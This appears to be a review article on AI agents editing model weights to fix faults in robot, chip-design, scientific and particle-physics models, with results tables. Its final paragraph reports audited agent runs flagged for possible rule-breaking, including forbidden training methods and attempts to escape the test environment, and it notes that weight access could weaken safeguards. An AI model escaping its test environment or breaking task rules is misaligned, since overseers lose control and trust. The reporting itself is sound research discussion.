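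The correction also improved performance on two tasks that were not used to make it. Success at picking up eyeglasses rose from 22 to 44 of 64, and success at putting a cube to the left of a bowl rose from 8 to 36 of 64. Success at putting the cube to the right of the bowl stayed at 0 of 32. Nobody had predicted which tasks would improve.

The edit caused no significant harm on other tasks, but those tests were small and the simulator was unpredictable. The unedited model succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on one task, but in only 8 when the researchers reran it from the same starts. Abbas and Seraj estimate that a comparison of 32 pairs can reliably detect only changes of about 27 percentage points or more.

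### Seven editors working alone

Abbas and Seraj then tested whether AI systems could do the diagnosis without their help. They gave seven Claude Opus sessions one faulty task each. Each editor could record activations and try other instructions, but it couldn't see the paper or the other editors' work. It could test at most two edits on practice attempts, then had to submit one edit or leave the model unchanged. The researchers tested the submissions on 64 new starts:

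| Task | Submission | Successes before → after | Fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube then banana in bowl | Edit | 11 → 27 | 22 / 6 |
| Pick up eyeglasses | Edit | 18 → 27 | 18 / 9 |
| Mustard bottle into left bin | Edit | 8 → 11 | 9 / 6 |
| Cube to left of bowl | No edit | – | – |
| Stack three cubes | No edit | – | – |
| Stack yellow block on red | No edit | – | – |
| Pick up flat box | No edit | – | – |

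Only the first submission passed, with a p-value of 0.026 after allowing for the seven tasks. Its editor discovered on its own that the instruction "Put the cube in the bowl" prevented the early releases. It then changed 1,024 values that control the gripper, but only in states like the early releases. In a later comparison on 64 other starts, this edit succeeded 30 times and the researchers' edit succeeded 55 times.

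Submitting no edit can be good judgement, and two of the four editors that submitted none had tried an edit in practice without success. But an editor's decision to leave the model alone doesn't show that the fault can't be fixed. One of the four was assigned the task of placing a cube to the left of a bowl, and the edit built for the cube and banana task greatly improved performance on it.

Correcting a bad decision may also not be enough to complete the task. After the main study, the editor for stacking three cubes got more time and wrote an edit to stop the gripper from closing on empty air. The edit cut these mistakes from 73 to 5, but successes on 64 new starts rose only from 35 to 39, because 17 failures became successes and 13 successes became failures. The robot still often failed to place the third cube. Abbas and Seraj conclude that editing suits faults where some input already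 makes the model behave correctly, and that other faults need training.

These cases seem hard to tell apart from the weights alone. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether AI models could distinguish impossible edits from difficult ones, and three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. The robot editors had an advantage because they could try other instructions to see whether the skill was present. In the benchmark's repair tasks, no AI model came close to matching gradient-based repairs of language models.

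### Letting tests choose the edits

In *Kolpona* (Farazi, Uddin and colleagues, 2026), Claude proposed edits to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Test programs can check each design, so no person has to judge it. Claude worked under the researchers' supervision, looking for recurring mistakes on practice tasks and writing units to counter them. For an input x, each unit adds:

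u × silu(g·x) × (p·x)

The function silu is smooth and close to zero for very negative inputs, so g determines when the unit is active. The list p measures a signal in the input, and u changes the scores of particular next words. For example, one unit blocks the digits 2 to 9 after the model has started a binary number.

To test an edit, the researchers ran the original and edited models on new practice tasks with the same random seeds. They kept the edit if it removed the intended mistake, caused no new kind of mistake and fixed more tasks than it broke. A useless edit would meet the last condition almost half the time, so they also tested the combined edits on a larger set of practice tasks.

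They also proved a simple limit on what any edit can gain:

gain in accuracy = share of answers changed × (share of those fixed − share of those broken)

If an edit changes 10% of answers, fixing 30% of those and breaking 10%, accuracy rises by only 2 percentage points. The table shows the combined effect of edits to 16 units:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 31.7% | 55.4% |
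| RTLLM | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| CVDP | 9.0% | 17.3% |
| ChipBench | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| MBPP+ (Python) | 67.7% | 77.5% |
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 84.8% | 91.5% |

The researchers used an early VerilogEval result to choose what to fix next, but used none of the other benchmarks while making the edits. Much of the improvement seems to come from fixing one general fault. The original model often kept reasoning until it reached its length limit, without giving an answer. The first round of edits addressed this and accounted for 12.9 of the 23.7 points gained on VerilogEval. On RTLLM, the model finished reasoning in 99% of answers, up from 31%. The same fix may also explain the gains in Python, so they are weaker evidence that the corrections for specific Verilog mistakes generalise.

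*HypoLoop* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave the language model a narrower job and used new scientific measurements as feedback instead of human corrections. After each batch, DeepSeek or Claude proposed which weights to edit and how much each error should count. A numerical solver then calculated the edit, which was used only if it passed validation on part of the data. The edited model predicted the next batch of measurements before they arrived, so each new batch tested it on unseen data.

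In one task, a model that estimates distances from photographs overestimated them by 1.4 metres on average. The accepted plan weighted each error r by e²ʳ, with the weight kept between 0.2 and 5, where r is positive for distances that are too long. An error of 0.5 therefore counted 2.7 times as much as an error of zero, and an error of −0.5 counted 0.37 times as much. When Claude revised the whole plan after each batch, the final error was 10.6% lower than when the first plan stayed in place. With DeepSeek, the difference was about 0.8%.

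Letting the language model move the edit to other weights helped more in a task based on Burgers' equation, which describes a simple kind of fluid flow. It reduced the error by 58.8% with DeepSeek and 47.7% with Claude, compared with editing the same number of weights in fixed places.

Another version of HypoLoop adjusted the fitting settings with a numerical rule instead of asking the language model to revise them. Across all 22 tasks, the rule did better than the language model on 14 and worse on 6 when the model was DeepSeek, and better on 10 and worse on 8 when it was Claude. In both versions, the language model chose at the start which weights could be edited, so the comparison tests only its later advice.

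### Agents, autoencoders and fine-tuning on one fault

*Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, 2026) compares edits designed by researchers with edits written by AI agents. The edits were meant to fix OmniLearned, a model that classifies jets (sprays of particles produced in collisions). At one setting, the model recognised 80% of the jets that came from W bosons. Adding a single photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum cut this to 54%, although a photon with so little momentum should make almost no difference.

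The researchers traced the fault to a spurious feature. Two of the training datasets had different minimum energies for recording neutral particles, so a very faint one revealed which dataset a jet came from. They then compared three repairs:

- **Autoencoder edit:** The researchers found the attention heads that responded to faint particles and a matching autoencoder component for each. They removed each component's direction, u, by changing the head's weights from W to W(I − uuᵀ).
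- **Agent edit:** Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the edit without gradients, using at most 50 queries to the model.
- **Fine-tuning:** The researchers designed a training error that penalised the fault and protected the model's other responses.

The table shows results on held-out jets. A value of 1 means the response is as strong as in the original model. The agent results are medians of three runs.

| Repair | Response to faint particles, small model | Response to faint particles, large model | Response to real physical changes, small model | Parameters changed, small model |
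|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder edit | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| Agent edit | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.01 | 10,122 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 63,240 |

The autoencoder edit worked less well in the large model because the fault involved more attention heads. The agents' repairs worked at least as well as fine-tuning and preserved more of the model's useful responses, but their quality varied between runs.

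All three repairs carried over to the small model's other jet classes. The researchers also trained a new predictor of jet mass on the repaired activations. Adding a faint photon changed its predictions by 1.1 GeV after the agent or autoencoder edit and by 5.0 GeV after fine-tuning, compared with 10.6 GeV without a repair. In the part of the medium-sized OmniLearned model that generates jets, two of the agents' three edits left the fault at full strength, while fine-tuning removed it.

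The table doesn't show that the agents could also ask for the right prediction for any jet. The researchers produced these predictions by deleting the faint neutral particles before running the original model. This filter alone reduced the response to 0.01. As with the reworded robot instruction, people already had a change to the input that fixed the fault, and the edit changed the weights to reproduce its effect.

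### What people still supply

The table shows who or what did each job in these studies.

| Study | Defined the error | Diagnosed it | Proposed the edit | Decided whether to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrodi and colleagues | Image labels | GPT-4o, using concepts named by people | GPT-4o | Researchers, after scaling it back |
| Abbas and Seraj, seven editors | Simulator's success check | Claude | Claude | Claude, then the researchers' held-out test |
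| Farazi and colleagues | Test programs | Claude, with supervision | Claude | Researchers, using paired tests |
| Li and colleagues | New measurements | DeepSeek or Claude | Language model and numerical solver | Automatic validation |
| Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues, agent edits | Researchers | Claude, with different amounts of help | Claude | Researchers' held-out test |

People still define what counts as an error, even when software applies the definition. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found the jet fault while preparing a control for another study, and used a principle from physics to recognise it as a fault. Repairing it barely changed accuracy on ordinary jets, so a standard accuracy test would probably have missed it. Automatic checks can also be wrong. In the robot study, the simulator overcounted cases of the arm grabbing the wrong object first.

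An agent can sometimes find the reason for an error, as the successful robot editor did, but help from people improves the repair. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues gave their agents three levels of information and measured how far the repaired model's predictions remained from the right ones, as a fraction of the original distance. In the small model, the median was 0.33 when the agents had only a description of the fault, 0.12 when they could see the right predictions, and 0.08 when they knew the cause and the exact filter. In the large model, the medians were 0.32, 0.10 and 0.19. Seeing the right predictions helped in both models, but a full explanation improved on that only in the small one.

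People also have to choose an acceptance test that suits the fault and keep it out of the editor's control. An automatic audit in *WeightBench* flagged 39 of 312 runs for possible rule-breaking, such as using forbidden training methods or trying to escape the test environment. Nobody had reviewed the flagged runs when the paper appeared, so some may have been false alarms. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues warn that direct access to weights could also let someone deliberately bias a model or weaken its safeguards. A test that measured only the original fault could miss either change.
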